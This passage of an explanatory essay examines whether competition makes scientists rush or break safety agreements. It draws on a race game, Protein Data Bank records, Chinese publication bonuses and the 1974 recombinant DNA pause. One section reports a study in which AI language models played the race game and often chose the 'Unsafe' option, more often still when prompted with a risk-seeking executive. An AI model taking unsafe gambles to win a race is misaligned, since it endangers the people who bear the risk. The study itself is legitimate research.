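When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, both would do much better by always choosing Safe. But a tiny lead is very valuable because second place wins none of the prize. Even at 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, at a 10% risk of losing it.

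Of the 471 people recruited, 338 remained in the main analysis. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a gambling task given beforehand would predict who took risks in the race, but the data supported neither prediction.

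The higher figure at 10% is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added that version after seeing the first results. Of its players, 69% were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two versions. In a regression that controls for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the difference is not statistically significant.

Their more interesting findings come from analyses they had not planned, in which the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In one version of the regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the worry that one team's breach makes the next more likely, although Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the associations don't isolate cause and effect.

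The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the estimate was statistically significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) and not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the estimates point in the opposite direction.

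Every player in this experiment had a rival and the prize was always the same, so the results can't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without a competitor, or with a prize for second place. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments on contests in which people often took more risk when the winner got a larger share.

### AI models in the same race

Han and Fernández Domingos also worked on a follow-up preprint, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), in which AI language models played the race against each other. It compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds, using 60 sequences of play from each model and 340 from people.

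| Players | Share of Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models (Google) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human average, but its pattern of play was different. People varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range. GPT-5-nano's reaction to falling behind also depended on the prompt. In races with three to five players, it chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as having a strong appetite for risk, those figures were 63% and 50%.

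It isn't clear that the models were reasoning about the race at all. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. That model wasn't among the seven in the comparison, and larger models may do better. Even so, the percentages in the table describe how particular models responded to particular prompts, and would be a poor guide to how an AI system running a laboratory would behave.

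### From the games to real laboratories

The tile game gives the clearest evidence that rivalry itself causes haste, since students in a race had the same task as students playing alone. The simulation only weakly confirms this, because its result follows from the assumption that people who take more time risk losing credit.

The size of the effect is much less certain. A student who came second lost the chance of 15 cents, but a scientist might lose a job or a grant, which could make haste more tempting. The students also had fewer ways to avoid the race. Tiokhin and Derex point out that a scientist who hears that a rival is far ahead can switch to another problem. Mistakes can also do more harm to a scientist, because later work often builds on earlier results, whereas an error on one grid in the game had no effect on the next.

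The technology race leaves out the people who would normally object to an unsafe choice. Its players were anonymous strangers who met for one race, so a reckless player did not have to face colleagues afterward. A setback destroyed only the winner's own earnings, so it could not hurt anyone else. A person who gambles with £2 may be far more careful with a dangerous experiment, or may run it anyway because most of the harm would fall on others.

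The players had also made no promise to choose Safe. Choosing Unsafe was a risky move within the rules, so it is weak evidence of whether the same person would break an agreement with colleagues. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring or a coordinated slowdown to the game. A version in which pairs could first agree to play Safe, with a penalty for breaking the agreement, would test the waiting example directly.

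## Deposit records and a survey of structural biologists

In most fields, nobody keeps a record of the teams that lose a priority race. A laboratory that sees its result in a rival's paper may drop the project, and outsiders never learn that it was competing. Structural biologists leave a record because journals require them to upload each protein structure to the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive, before publishing it. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and has grown to more than 150,000.

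Every entry gives the date the team uploaded its structure and the date the archive made it public. The archive also groups proteins by the similarity of their amino acid sequences, so researchers can find teams that solved the same molecule at the same time. It scores each structure on its precision and its fit to the experimental data. Hill and Stein used the dates in *Scooped!* to measure what a team loses by coming second, and the scores in *Race to the Bottom* to test their model's prediction that scientists rush the most promising work.

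### Finding the teams that lost

An uploaded structure stays hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Even the journal's reviewers see only a receipt. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure anyway, so abandoned projects become visible too.

Hill and Stein count two projects as a race if the losing team uploaded its structure before the winner's became public. The losers had therefore finished the work without seeing the winner's result, and would probably have had priority if the winner had not existed.

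In one such race, groups at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine worked on the same enzyme attached to its partner protein. Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure in March 2013, a week before Leiden, and its structure was released in June, two months before Leiden's. The Irvine paper came out in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, compared with 39 for the Leiden paper in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. The Leiden group noted in its paper that the Irvine group had found an arrangement "essentially identical with ours".

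Hill and Stein found 1,611 priority races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5% of the total. They excluded races in which the two structures became public less than two weeks apart, because the order of such close finishes is unclear.

### What second place costs

The 21% loss of citations used in the waiting example covers the five years after publication. Scooped papers were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the field's ten leading journals, and 24% less likely to be among the most-cited tenth of papers from their year. Scooped projects were only 2.6% less likely to be published. The losing paper received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

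Most of this citation loss comes from where the paper appears. When Hill and Stein compare papers within the same journal, the citation gap shrinks to 4%. Editors and reviewers seem to care much more about novelty than readers do. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper submitted after a rival's had come out. The scooped papers they did publish were already far along in review when the rival's came out.

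Being scooped also affects scientists' later work. Five years later, members of scooped teams were about 6% less likely than members of winning teams to be uploading structures. Their later papers received 20% fewer citations, and the gap was larger for novices (34%) than for veterans (16%). Young scientists therefore have more reason to fear losing a race than the 21% figure for a single paper suggests.

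These comparisons would overstate the penalty for coming second if better teams usually won. Of the winning teams, 28% came from universities ranked in the world's top 50, compared with 22% of the losing teams. But the two groups' structures were almost equal in quality, and Hill and Stein adjust for the team characteristics they can observe. Winners may still have had some hidden advantage, in which case the true penalty would be a little smaller.

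Reputation also affects how two teams share the credit. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of their combined citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. In the waiting example described earlier, slower teams had the strongest reason to break a pause. If those teams are also little known, they may gain less from finishing first than the example assumes, at least for ordinary results that bring no public fame.

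A more important limit for voluntary restraint is that the 21% figure applies to teams that had completed their work when the rival published. Hill and Stein found that teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after uploading. The slower teams used the time to add structures, write more about what the protein does, and build on the winner's result, which made up for part of a growing penalty. A team that observes a moratorium may not even have run the experiment when a rival breaks it, so its loss would probably be well above 21%.

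### What scientists expect to lose

In September 2019, Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 scientists who had recently published protein structures and asked them to imagine that a competitor might scoop a paper they had just submitted. They received 822 replies.

| | Respondents' average estimate | Measured in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
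| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% |

The errors compound when the chance of being scooped is multiplied by the share of citations lost. The expected citation loss is about 16% on the respondents' figures, roughly 25 times the loss of about 0.6% on the measured ones. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025).

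Only 9% of the scientists replied, and those who worry most about being scooped may have been more likely to answer. The 3% also covers only the last few months of a project, when few rivals have time to finish first. Scientists who have spent years on a protein may have been thinking of a longer period than the question specified. Still, respondents were too pessimistic even when Hill and Stein compared their answers with the projects most like the hypothetical one, and a ninefold overestimate is large enough that these objections could explain part of it without explaining it all.

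Hill and Stein suggest that better information might ease these fears, but they did not test whether scientists who learn the true figures behave differently.

### Promising proteins, poorer structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein combine three measurements into a single quality index. The first is resolution, which describes how fine a detail the X-ray data reveal. It is measured in angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre), and lower is better. The second is R-free, which measures how well the scientist's model predicts the tenth of the data that the scientist set aside. The third is the share of the protein's chain that bends at implausible angles, which usually indicates a mistake. The archive calculates or checks all three, so a team can't inflate its own score.

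They also needed to know which proteins looked promising before anyone had solved them, so they predicted each structure's citations from facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction is rough and accounts for about 18% of the variation in the papers' citation rankings. The sample was 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

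Of these, 16,215 came from ordinary university and company laboratories. Hill and Stein compare proteins in this group at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. About 10% of the more promising proteins were in a race, compared with about 6% of the less promising ones. Teams finished the more promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, an 11% reduction in time, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

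To check whether careless scientists were drawn to famous proteins, Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist. Quality was still lower on the more promising projects, by about half a standard deviation. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant, but speed is the less reliable measure because it leaves out the months or years a team may spend growing a crystal.

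Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Larger proteins are usually harder, so Hill and Stein adjusted for size, but this reduced the estimated quality gap by only about a tenth.

The most direct test of competition's effect gave a weaker result. Projects that were actually in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the threat of a rival, which records of actual races measure badly because many scientists who feared a rival never had one. They therefore used human proteins as a proxy for the threat. Human proteins attract more competitors than similar proteins from other species because they may have medical uses, and they are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality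 by 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate holds only if human proteins differ from others in no other way that affects quality. Their argument about perceived threat is plausible, but the evidence linking competition to quality is still indirect.

### Teams with less to gain from being first

The most persuasive of those comparisons involves structural genomics groups, which governments funded to work systematically through the unsolved proteins and cover as many different protein shapes as possible. In the United States, these groups belonged to the Protein Structure Initiative, which cost nearly $1 billion between 2000 and 2015. Scientists in structural genomics groups had little reason to race. Only 19% of the structures they uploaded appeared in a journal article, compared with 83% of those from other laboratories.

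If the structures of promising proteins were of lower quality only because those proteins were harder, the structural genomics groups should have had as much trouble with them as other laboratories did. Hill and Stein found that quality was about the same in both kinds of laboratory for the least promising proteins, but that a gap opened as the proteins became more promising. Structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on the more promising proteins, while other laboratories spent less time on them. Hill and Stein estimate that, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of promise, competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months. They consider these estimates cautious because the structural genomics groups may also have cared a little about priority.

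Scientists were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of laboratory. The structural genomics groups had larger teams, with about eight people credited per structure rather than five, and usually worked on simpler proteins. A fixed advantage would not matter, since it would raise quality for obscure and famous proteins alike. The comparison would fail if the advantage grew with a protein's importance, for instance if these groups had avoided the hardest of the famous proteins. That is possible, but competition is the simpler explanation.

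The comparison also suggests what a different pay scheme can do. In Kellogg Insight, Hill describes the "workman-like approach" of the Protein Structure Initiative, which paid laboratories to work through lists of proteins without pressing them to write many papers. This approach suits a task that funders can write down as a list, but it would be harder to use in a field where the important questions are still unclear.

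### The price of doing the work again

A rushed result might do little harm if someone soon improves it. An ornithologist who publishes a hurried survey of 350 bird species can add another 350 later without repeating the first half. Structural biologists usually can't build on rushed work. Hill and Stein give the example of a scientist who could determine a structure at 2.5 angstrom resolution in a year, or at 3 angstroms in six months. If she rushes, a colleague who wants the better version must grow new crystals and spend the full year, so the field spends 18 months on work that should have taken 12.

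The difference between 2.5 and 3 angstroms can matter in medicine, since drug designers generally need a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better. About 35% of the structures from laboratories outside the structural genomics groups do not reach that resolution.

Other scientists eventually repair most of the damage. Hill and Stein compared the first structure deposited for each protein with the best one deposited later, and found that later work recovers about 75% of the lost quality. The first improvement takes 3.1 years on average, and the best version takes 4.1 years.

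They estimate the cost by multiplying the number of later structures that might be repairs by the price of solving one, which they put at about $120,000. The strictest count includes only the 18,963 later versions that brought a full improvement in quality, and the loosest includes all 54,816 repeated structures. With prices from $80,000 to $160,000 per structure, the total since 1971 is between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, and the middle of that range is about what the Human Genome Project cost.

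The upper figure is surely too high an estimate of the money lost to haste. Scientists solve a known protein again for many reasons, for example to see it attached to a different molecule. Some later structures are presumably better because X-ray equipment improved. And if a first structure makes the next one cheaper to solve, each repair costs less than the calculation assumes. Hill and Stein offer the range only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and they leave out losses from delayed drugs or discoveries.

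### Asking scientists about races

Records from one archive can't show whether other fields behave the same way, so Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment. They asked scientists to imagine a project with some early results. They randomly told some respondents that another team was almost certainly doing the same work, and others that almost certainly no other team was.

The 309 structural biologists who answered said they would take 11 months to finish if they had a rival and 17 months if they had none. They also said that with a rival they would do slightly fewer of six checks before submitting, such as repeating the main experiment, reviewing their analysis or proofreading the manuscript, and their average score for these checks was 3.4% lower than without one. Scientists expecting to publish in a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% among those expecting to publish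 in a middling one.

It is curious that time would fall by a third but checks by only 3.4%. Perhaps scientists would work longer hours, although the students in the tile game did not speed up when they had a rival. The scientists surveyed may also have been reluctant to admit that they would skip a check, a bias that Hill and Stein acknowledge.

A wider version of the questionnaire went to nearly 100,000 researchers, and 8,237 in ten fields completed it. In every field, including ecology, condensed-matter physics and social psychology, respondents who imagined a rival said they would finish sooner. They also reported fewer checks in ten of the eleven groups that Hill and Stein analysed, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. But structural biologists linked a project's importance to the likelihood of a rival more strongly than any other group did, so haste probably harms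 important work less in other fields.

Fear of being scooped is much older than the archive's race records. In a survey that Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, as Hill and Stein summarise it, nearly two-thirds of scientists said they had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately to very concerned about being scooped on their current work. The two-thirds figure can be reconciled with a 3% risk per paper, because a scientist who runs that risk on each of 30 papers has about a 60% chance of being scooped at least once.

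The evidence that competition leads to outright misconduct is weaker. Melissa Anderson and colleagues (2007), whom Hill and Stein cite, held focus groups in which scientists blamed competition for secrecy, careless work and sabotage of rivals. Focus groups can reveal that such things happen, but not how often, or whether a saboteur would have behaved better in a less competitive field.

### The custom of leaving a claimed protein alone

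Early crystallographers left a protein to the first team that announced it had grown crystals. The historian Bruno Strasser, whom Hill and Stein quote, sums up the rule as "hands off".

The custom suited the work. Growing a crystal depends heavily on luck, so success is more likely when several teams try at once. Turning the crystal into a structure is mostly patient labour, and a second team adds little. Under the custom, scientists competed to grow the crystal, and the winner could then work out the structure carefully.

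The waiting example suggests one reason the custom faded as the field grew, since the penalty needed to hold everyone back rises with the number of teams. The actual penalty probably falls in a larger field, because a scientist who jumps a claim no longer has to face the same few dozen colleagues for the rest of a career. No one seems to have recorded how often scientists broke the custom, so its decline is known mainly from recollections and histories.

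Structural biologists became more secretive because a structure is expensive to produce and easy for a competitor to exploit. In the 2019 survey, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never circulated a paper before a journal published it.

Another norm in the same field, depositing structures in a public archive, fared better. For years, the Protein Data Bank tried to persuade scientists to share their structures through direct appeals, public cajoling and even prize drawings, but many preferred to withhold their data as long as possible to stay ahead of competitors. In the 1990s, most journals began to require authors to deposit their structures, and in 1998 leading journals agreed that the data should become public at the same time as the paper. Hill and Stein treat the archive as a nearly complete record of the field's discoveries. Editors could check for a deposit and refuse to publish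 a paper without one, whereas scientists who ignored the "hands off" custom risked only their colleagues' disapproval.

Neither norm protected anyone's safety. It was discourteous to take a protein that another scientist had claimed, and uploading a blurry structure broke no rule, since the archive publicly displays the quality scores. The archive does not record whether a laboratory skipped a safety review or ignored an ethics committee, and none of the six checks in the questionnaire concerned either. A scientist who would proofread less carefully to beat a rival might still refuse to run a forbidden experiment, especially if it could end a career.

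## Cash bonuses for papers in China

From about 1990, Chinese universities paid their researchers cash for papers in international journals, on top of the usual credit. Critics have blamed these bonuses for haste and fraud in Chinese science. The bonuses are therefore a natural test of how scientists respond to being paid for papers, and of whether rewards push them to break rules.

### What universities paid

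*Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) traces the practice to the physics department of Nanjing University, which offered $25 for each paper in the Web of Science, an index made up largely of international journals. Nanjing had more papers in the index than any other Chinese university for seven years in a row in the 1990s, and other institutions copied its policy. Because some universities kept their bonuses confidential so that competitors couldn't match them, Quan and colleagues searched university websites for policy documents and got a few privately from staff. They collected 168 documents from 100 universities, dating from 1999 to 2016 and covering science, engineering and medicine. The sample isn't random, and its lowest-tier universities are stronger in research than most of that tier.

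The bonus for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000, depending mostly on the journal. The table gives average bonuses in US dollars.

| Journal | All tiers, 2008 | All tiers, 2016 | Top-tier universities, 2016 | Lowest-tier universities, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | 26,212 | 43,783 | 38,846 | 63,187 |
| *PNAS* | 3,156 | 3,513 | 2,704 | 5,488 |
| *PLOS One* | 1,096 | 984 | 401 | 1,661 |
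| *LIBRI* (library science) | 650 | 484 | 216 | 642 |

Quan and colleagues were surprised that the universities with the smallest budgets paid the most. They suggest that these universities had the greatest need for papers.

The average bonus for a *Nature* or *Science* paper in 2016 was about five times a Chinese professor's average annual salary, which Quan and colleagues put at $8,600. The ratio is rough. Only the salary figure is adjusted for China's lower prices, which makes the bonus look smaller relative to pay than it was. But the salary figure comes from a 2012 book, and pay had presumably risen by 2016. Basic salary was also only part of many researchers' income. In a 2004 survey that Nautilus' *Fame Is Fortune in Sino-Science* cites, 43% of researchers said performance-linked pay made up more than half of their income.

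In some of the most famous awards, little of the money went to the researchers personally. In 2017 Sichuan Agricultural University gave 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million) to a team that had published in *Cell*. According to Enago's *Paid to Publish*, a blog post from a company that sells editing services to scientists, only 0.5 million yuan of this was for personal use, to be shared by 27 researchers, or less than $3,000 each. Ordinary bonuses were shared less widely, since 118 of the 168 policies paid only a paper's first author.

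### Paying for safe repetition

The largest earner that Quan and colleagues describe was a professor at Heilongjiang University named Gao. Between 2004 and 2009 he published 279 papers in a single journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, and collected more than half of all the cash that the university paid for publications. He looked for new crystal structures in his laboratory and reported about one a week. This safe work brought in more money than a long project would have.

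Gao is an extreme case, but his behaviour was a sensible response to the payments. A bonus for each acceptable paper favours work that is certain to produce one. A scientist in his position has little reason to race a rival for an important result, and even less reason to run an experiment that colleagues have agreed to avoid.

Universities gradually moved away from paying for the number of papers. Zhejiang University paid $900 for a *PLOS One* paper in 2002 and nothing in 2015, while its bonus for *Nature* or *Science* rose from $6,000 to $45,000. Quan and colleagues welcome this as a shift from quantity to quality. It probably also widened the gap in bonuses between finishing first and second. Under the 31 policies that paid the same amount for every indexed paper, a scooped team received as much as the winner if it still published. Under a policy graded by journal, a winner in *Science*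 would have earned $43,783 on the 2016 averages, and a runner-up in *PNAS* $3,513, or 92% less.

Few races end that way, because few papers reach *Science*. In Hill and Stein's records, being scooped only modestly lowered a paper's chance of reaching a leading journal, so many losing teams would have received bonuses similar to the winners'. Still, the way a university grades its payments can change how much a team loses by being scooped, even if the university never mentions priority.

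### More submissions to *Science*

Quan and colleagues credit the bonuses with a radical increase in China's international papers, but say in their limitations section that they did not check whether bonuses and output were correlated. By their figures, Chinese spending on research and development rose more than thirtyfold between 1995 and 2013, while indexed papers rose about seventeenfold. The extra research spending could explain much of the growth in papers.

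A comparison between countries gives better evidence. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) uses records of every research paper submitted to *Science* from 2000 to 2009. It covers 30 countries, 11 of which introduced national rewards for publishing during that decade. China, South Korea and Turkey paid cash to individual researchers. Germany and Spain linked publications to pay or promotion, and six other countries linked them to university funding.

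For each country, Franzoni and colleagues compared the years before and after the new policy, adjusting for spending on university research and for trends common to all 30 countries. The table shows their estimates converted into percentages.

| Type of reward | Change in submissions to *Science* | Change in papers published in *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for individuals | +46% | −2% (not statistically significant) |
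| Pay or promotion | +12% | +34% |
| University funding | +24% | +21% (not statistically significant) |

Cash bonuses were associated with the largest rise in submissions but no detectable rise in publications. *Science*'s acceptance rate for submissions from the countries that paid them fell by about a third. That estimate was no longer statistically significant after Franzoni and colleagues controlled for international collaboration and the editors' nationalities.

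A bonus of $43,783 makes a submission to *Science* worth trying even when the odds are poor. The journal accepted 7.3% of submissions over the decade. At that rate, the expected bonus is about $3,200 per submission, close to the bonus for a paper certain to be accepted by *PNAS*. The main drawback is a delay before sending the paper elsewhere.

The finding about publications is uncertain because only three countries paid cash, and the margin of error runs from about 46% fewer papers to about 78% more. *Science* also published about 800 research papers each year, so one country could gain space only if others lost it.

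The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors?* (2011) reported that bonuses "drive up submission rates", a stronger claim than that of Franzoni and colleagues, who write that they "cannot test for causality". The bonuses weren't assigned at random, and governments that introduced them may have been changing their universities in other ways at the same time. The starting dates are also imprecise. The study dates China's policy to 2001, when institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences began paying, but Nanjing had already been paying for a decade. Turkey's policy, dated to 2008, was in force for only the last two years of the data. Because the records don't identify individuals, the study can't determine whether bonuses persuaded more scientists to submit or the same scientists to submit more often.

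### The 2020 instruction

In February 2020, China's education and science ministries ordered universities to cancel rewards for papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), which is part of the Web of Science, according to China Daily's *China moves to change paper-reliant academic evaluation system in universities*. The article reports that they also called publication quotas for departments and individuals inappropriate. In the document itself, *关于规范高等学校SCI论文相关指标使用树立正确评价导向的若干意见* (Ministry of Education, 2020), the ministries blame "SCI supremacy" for impatience and a hunger for quick results, and ask evaluators to judge basic research by its originality and scientific value instead of the journal it appeared in.

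China's Ministry of Education required universities in the "Double First-Class" programme, a national plan to build world-class universities, to review their rules and report back by 31 July 2020. It asked other universities to follow the opinions in light of their own circumstances. The looser demand therefore applied to the lowest-tier universities, which had paid the most per paper.

Some universities had already stopped paying bonuses for papers. In 2018, five national bodies launched a campaign against judging researchers by their papers, titles, degrees and awards. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How China's New Policy May Change Researchers' Publishing Behavior* (2020) quotes a researcher whose university ended its bonuses for papers in indexed journals.

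Other institutions kept paying bonuses or started again. *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate* (Zou, 2024) describes Chinese media reports from June 2024 that two teams had each received 1 million yuan ($138,000) for a paper in *Nature*. One team worked at Nanjing University of Chinese Medicine, which had not previously published in the journal in its 70 years. Some academics questioned whether the awards defied government policy, while others said that universities could reward scholars as they liked. Two reported cases can't show how common such payments still are, but they suggest that bonuses did not end entirely in 2020.

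### Output, journals and retractions since 2020

When the order came out, Chinese researchers quoted in Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) welcomed it but said it could make the country less competitive in science. Output has not fallen. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) counts about 604,000 Chinese publications in Scopus, another large index, in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. The number of papers without foreign co-authors grew fastest, and their citations, adjusted for field and year, rose from 15% below the world average to about 1% above it.

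*The Securitization of Science* is a study of international collaboration and does not isolate the effect of ending bonuses. Output might have grown even faster if every university had kept paying them. Still, the figures count against the idea that Chinese science depended on bonuses for its volume of papers.

There is less evidence on whether researchers now choose different journals. In *关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施（试行）* (2020), trial measures issued alongside the instruction to universities, China's Ministry of Science and Technology asked that at least a third of the papers a basic researcher submits for evaluation come from Chinese journals. That should draw some good work away from foreign journals. But the Scopus figures record where authors work, not where their journals are based, so the rise in papers without foreign co-authors doesn't show that this has happened.

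Author counts are another possible sign of change. *PreprintMatch* (2022), which matched biomedical preprints to their published versions, found that Chinese papers had more authors than papers from similarly productive countries. It suggested that cash might be the reason, but most of the policies Quan and colleagues collected paid only the first author, so the bonuses gave the others little reason to add their names. *PreprintMatch* found no effect of the ban in its data.

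Retractions have been numerous since the ban. UKSG's *China conducts first nationwide review of retractions and research misconduct* (2024) cites a *Nature* count of more than 17,000 retraction notices since the start of 2021 for papers with Chinese co-authors. Hindawi alone retracted more than 9,600 papers in 2023, about 8,200 of which had a co-author in China.

These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of ending bonuses, because a retraction's date reflects when the journal acted. A paper retracted in 2021 may have earned its author a bonus years earlier, and a publisher that retracts thousands of papers in one year creates a peak unrelated to that year's incentives. Even at the 2018 rate, Chinese researchers would have produced about 1.8 million papers in three years, and the notices amount to less than 1% of that.

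Dishonesty has not disappeared. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites a survey published in 2024 in which 53.7% of trainee doctors at 17 hospitals in southwest China admitted to at least one form of misconduct. Without a comparable survey from before the ban, it is unclear whether misconduct has become more or less common. The study suggests that pressure from the Double First-Class programme may have kept the problem going. If so, a university that stops paying cash but still demands papers has removed only one of the reasons to cheat.

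Caixin's *China Tells Colleges to Look Into Retractions of Academic Papers* (2024) reports that in January 2024 the education ministry asked universities to find out why their researchers' papers had been retracted and to punish misconduct severely. Ending bonuses lowers the reward for a breach, and this request would also raise the penalty if universities comply.

### Do bonuses make scientists break rules?

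The best evidence linking bonuses to dishonesty comes from studies of papers published before 2020. Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, compared 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with unretracted papers from the same journals. Authors in China, South Korea and Turkey, the countries that paid cash, were more likely to have written a retracted paper, but authors in countries where publications affect careers or university funding were not. The link to cash was statistically significant when the analysis used each paper's last author, but not when it used the first author, who usually received the money. Fanelli and colleagues attribute this to the greater precision of the last-author data. They also concede that each group has too few countries to separate the effect of bonuses from that of national culture or weak misconduct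 rules.

In *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues (2022) avoided comparing countries by matching each of 293 *PLOS One* papers that contained suspiciously duplicated images with two clean papers from the same country. In China and South Korea, which pay cash bonuses for papers, the risk of duplication was higher for first authors at lower-ranked institutions and for early-career authors who published a lot. This pattern did not appear in other countries, where highly cited authors were less likely to have duplicated images.

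This fits the bonus explanation, since researchers at weaker universities earned more per paper and young researchers had less reputation to lose. But when the study sorted Chinese universities into the three national tiers, which correspond to large differences in bonuses, the lower tiers did not have a significantly higher risk. China also supplied 136 of the 146 problem papers from the cash-paying countries, so the result could reflect something else about Chinese universities, such as less training in research integrity. Duplicated images are also not always fraudulent. One journal investigated 59 papers with duplicated images and judged that only two showed an intention to deceive.

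Quan and colleagues also see a sign of trouble in the rise in corrections to papers by Chinese scholars, from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016. But this rise can't be counted as evidence of cheating, because authors usually correct their papers voluntarily, and the 2015 study treats corrections as a mark of integrity.

Bonuses therefore probably encourage speculative submissions, and they may encourage some researchers to fabricate data. None of these studies compared how often scientists with and without bonuses broke the rules that matter most for voluntary restraint, such as observing a moratorium, getting a safety committee's approval or protecting research subjects. The claim that bonuses lead to ethical breaches is inferred from individual scandals, such as that of He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. It is rarely clear from a scandal which of a scientist's several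 motives was decisive.

The effect of bonuses can also be tested outside China. South Korea's science ministry paid about $3,000 for a paper in a leading journal, and Turkey paid about $800 for a natural science paper in a top-ranked journal. Enago's *Are Pay-to-Publish Policies Making Chinese Scientists Rich?*, citing an article in *Science*, also lists institutions in Qatar, Taiwan, Oman and the United States that offered bonuses. If bonuses explain a Chinese scandal, similar scandals should be expected in these places, at least where the payments are large.

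Another reason to expect bonuses to encourage hidden fraud more than open defiance is that universities pay when a journal publishes the paper. A paper with a fabricated image can pass review and earn the full bonus, while one reporting an experiment that openly breaks a field's agreement earns nothing if editors reject it. The danger is greatest if a leading journal accepts such a paper, because universities that paid a few hundred dollars for routine work offered their largest bonuses for *Nature* and *Science*, and some would negotiate the amount.

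## The recombinant DNA pause and the 1977 race to clone the insulin gene

The evidence on whether scientists kept a promise to wait comes mostly from case histories, because citation records and bonus schedules can't show it. A good case history can establish who did what and when, but historians have to reconstruct motives from interviews, letters and testimony, and most of the witnesses have reputations to protect. People also remember breaches better than compliance, which gives reporters nothing to write about, and unnoticed breaches leave no record. So a case history can show how a race led to a breach, but not how often this happens. The 1977 insulin case is unusually well documented, partly because a patent lawsuit years later brought the researchers' notebooks and letters into court.

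### Why rivals accepted the 1974 pause

The pause had its origins in an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned in 1971 to splice together DNA from a monkey virus and a bacterial virus. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The monkey virus caused tumours in hamsters, and one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg dropped the experiment. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack complained that nobody should be allowed to "do the first, most messy experiments in secret" and then present colleagues with the result at a press conference.

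By 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had made gene splicing far easier, and worried biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Berg chaired it, and Boyer was a member. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until the hazards had been assessed. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting. About 150 people attended that meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety rules, which NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted on an interim basis the day the meeting ended. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

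Cook-Deegan knows of no violation during the voluntary phase. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this doesn't prove that everyone complied, but no rumour or later confession seems to have surfaced either. The apparent compliance is all the more striking because molecular biologists were competitive. Fredrickson, who directed NIH in the late 1970s, wrote that whatever anxieties they had were directed more towards "maintaining a competitive edge" than towards the germs they handled.

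Cook-Deegan thinks scientists observed the pause because they at first took the danger seriously, and soon also understood that a breach could lose them the public's trust and threaten the whole research effort. The terms of the pause probably helped too, since it covered only some experiments and everyone knew what would end it. Some of the strongest competitors had also proposed it, so scientists who waited had less reason to suspect that the leaders were secretly working. Cook-Deegan compares the pause to a motor race in which drivers "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag". He doubts that scientists would have accepted a permanent limit on their speed.

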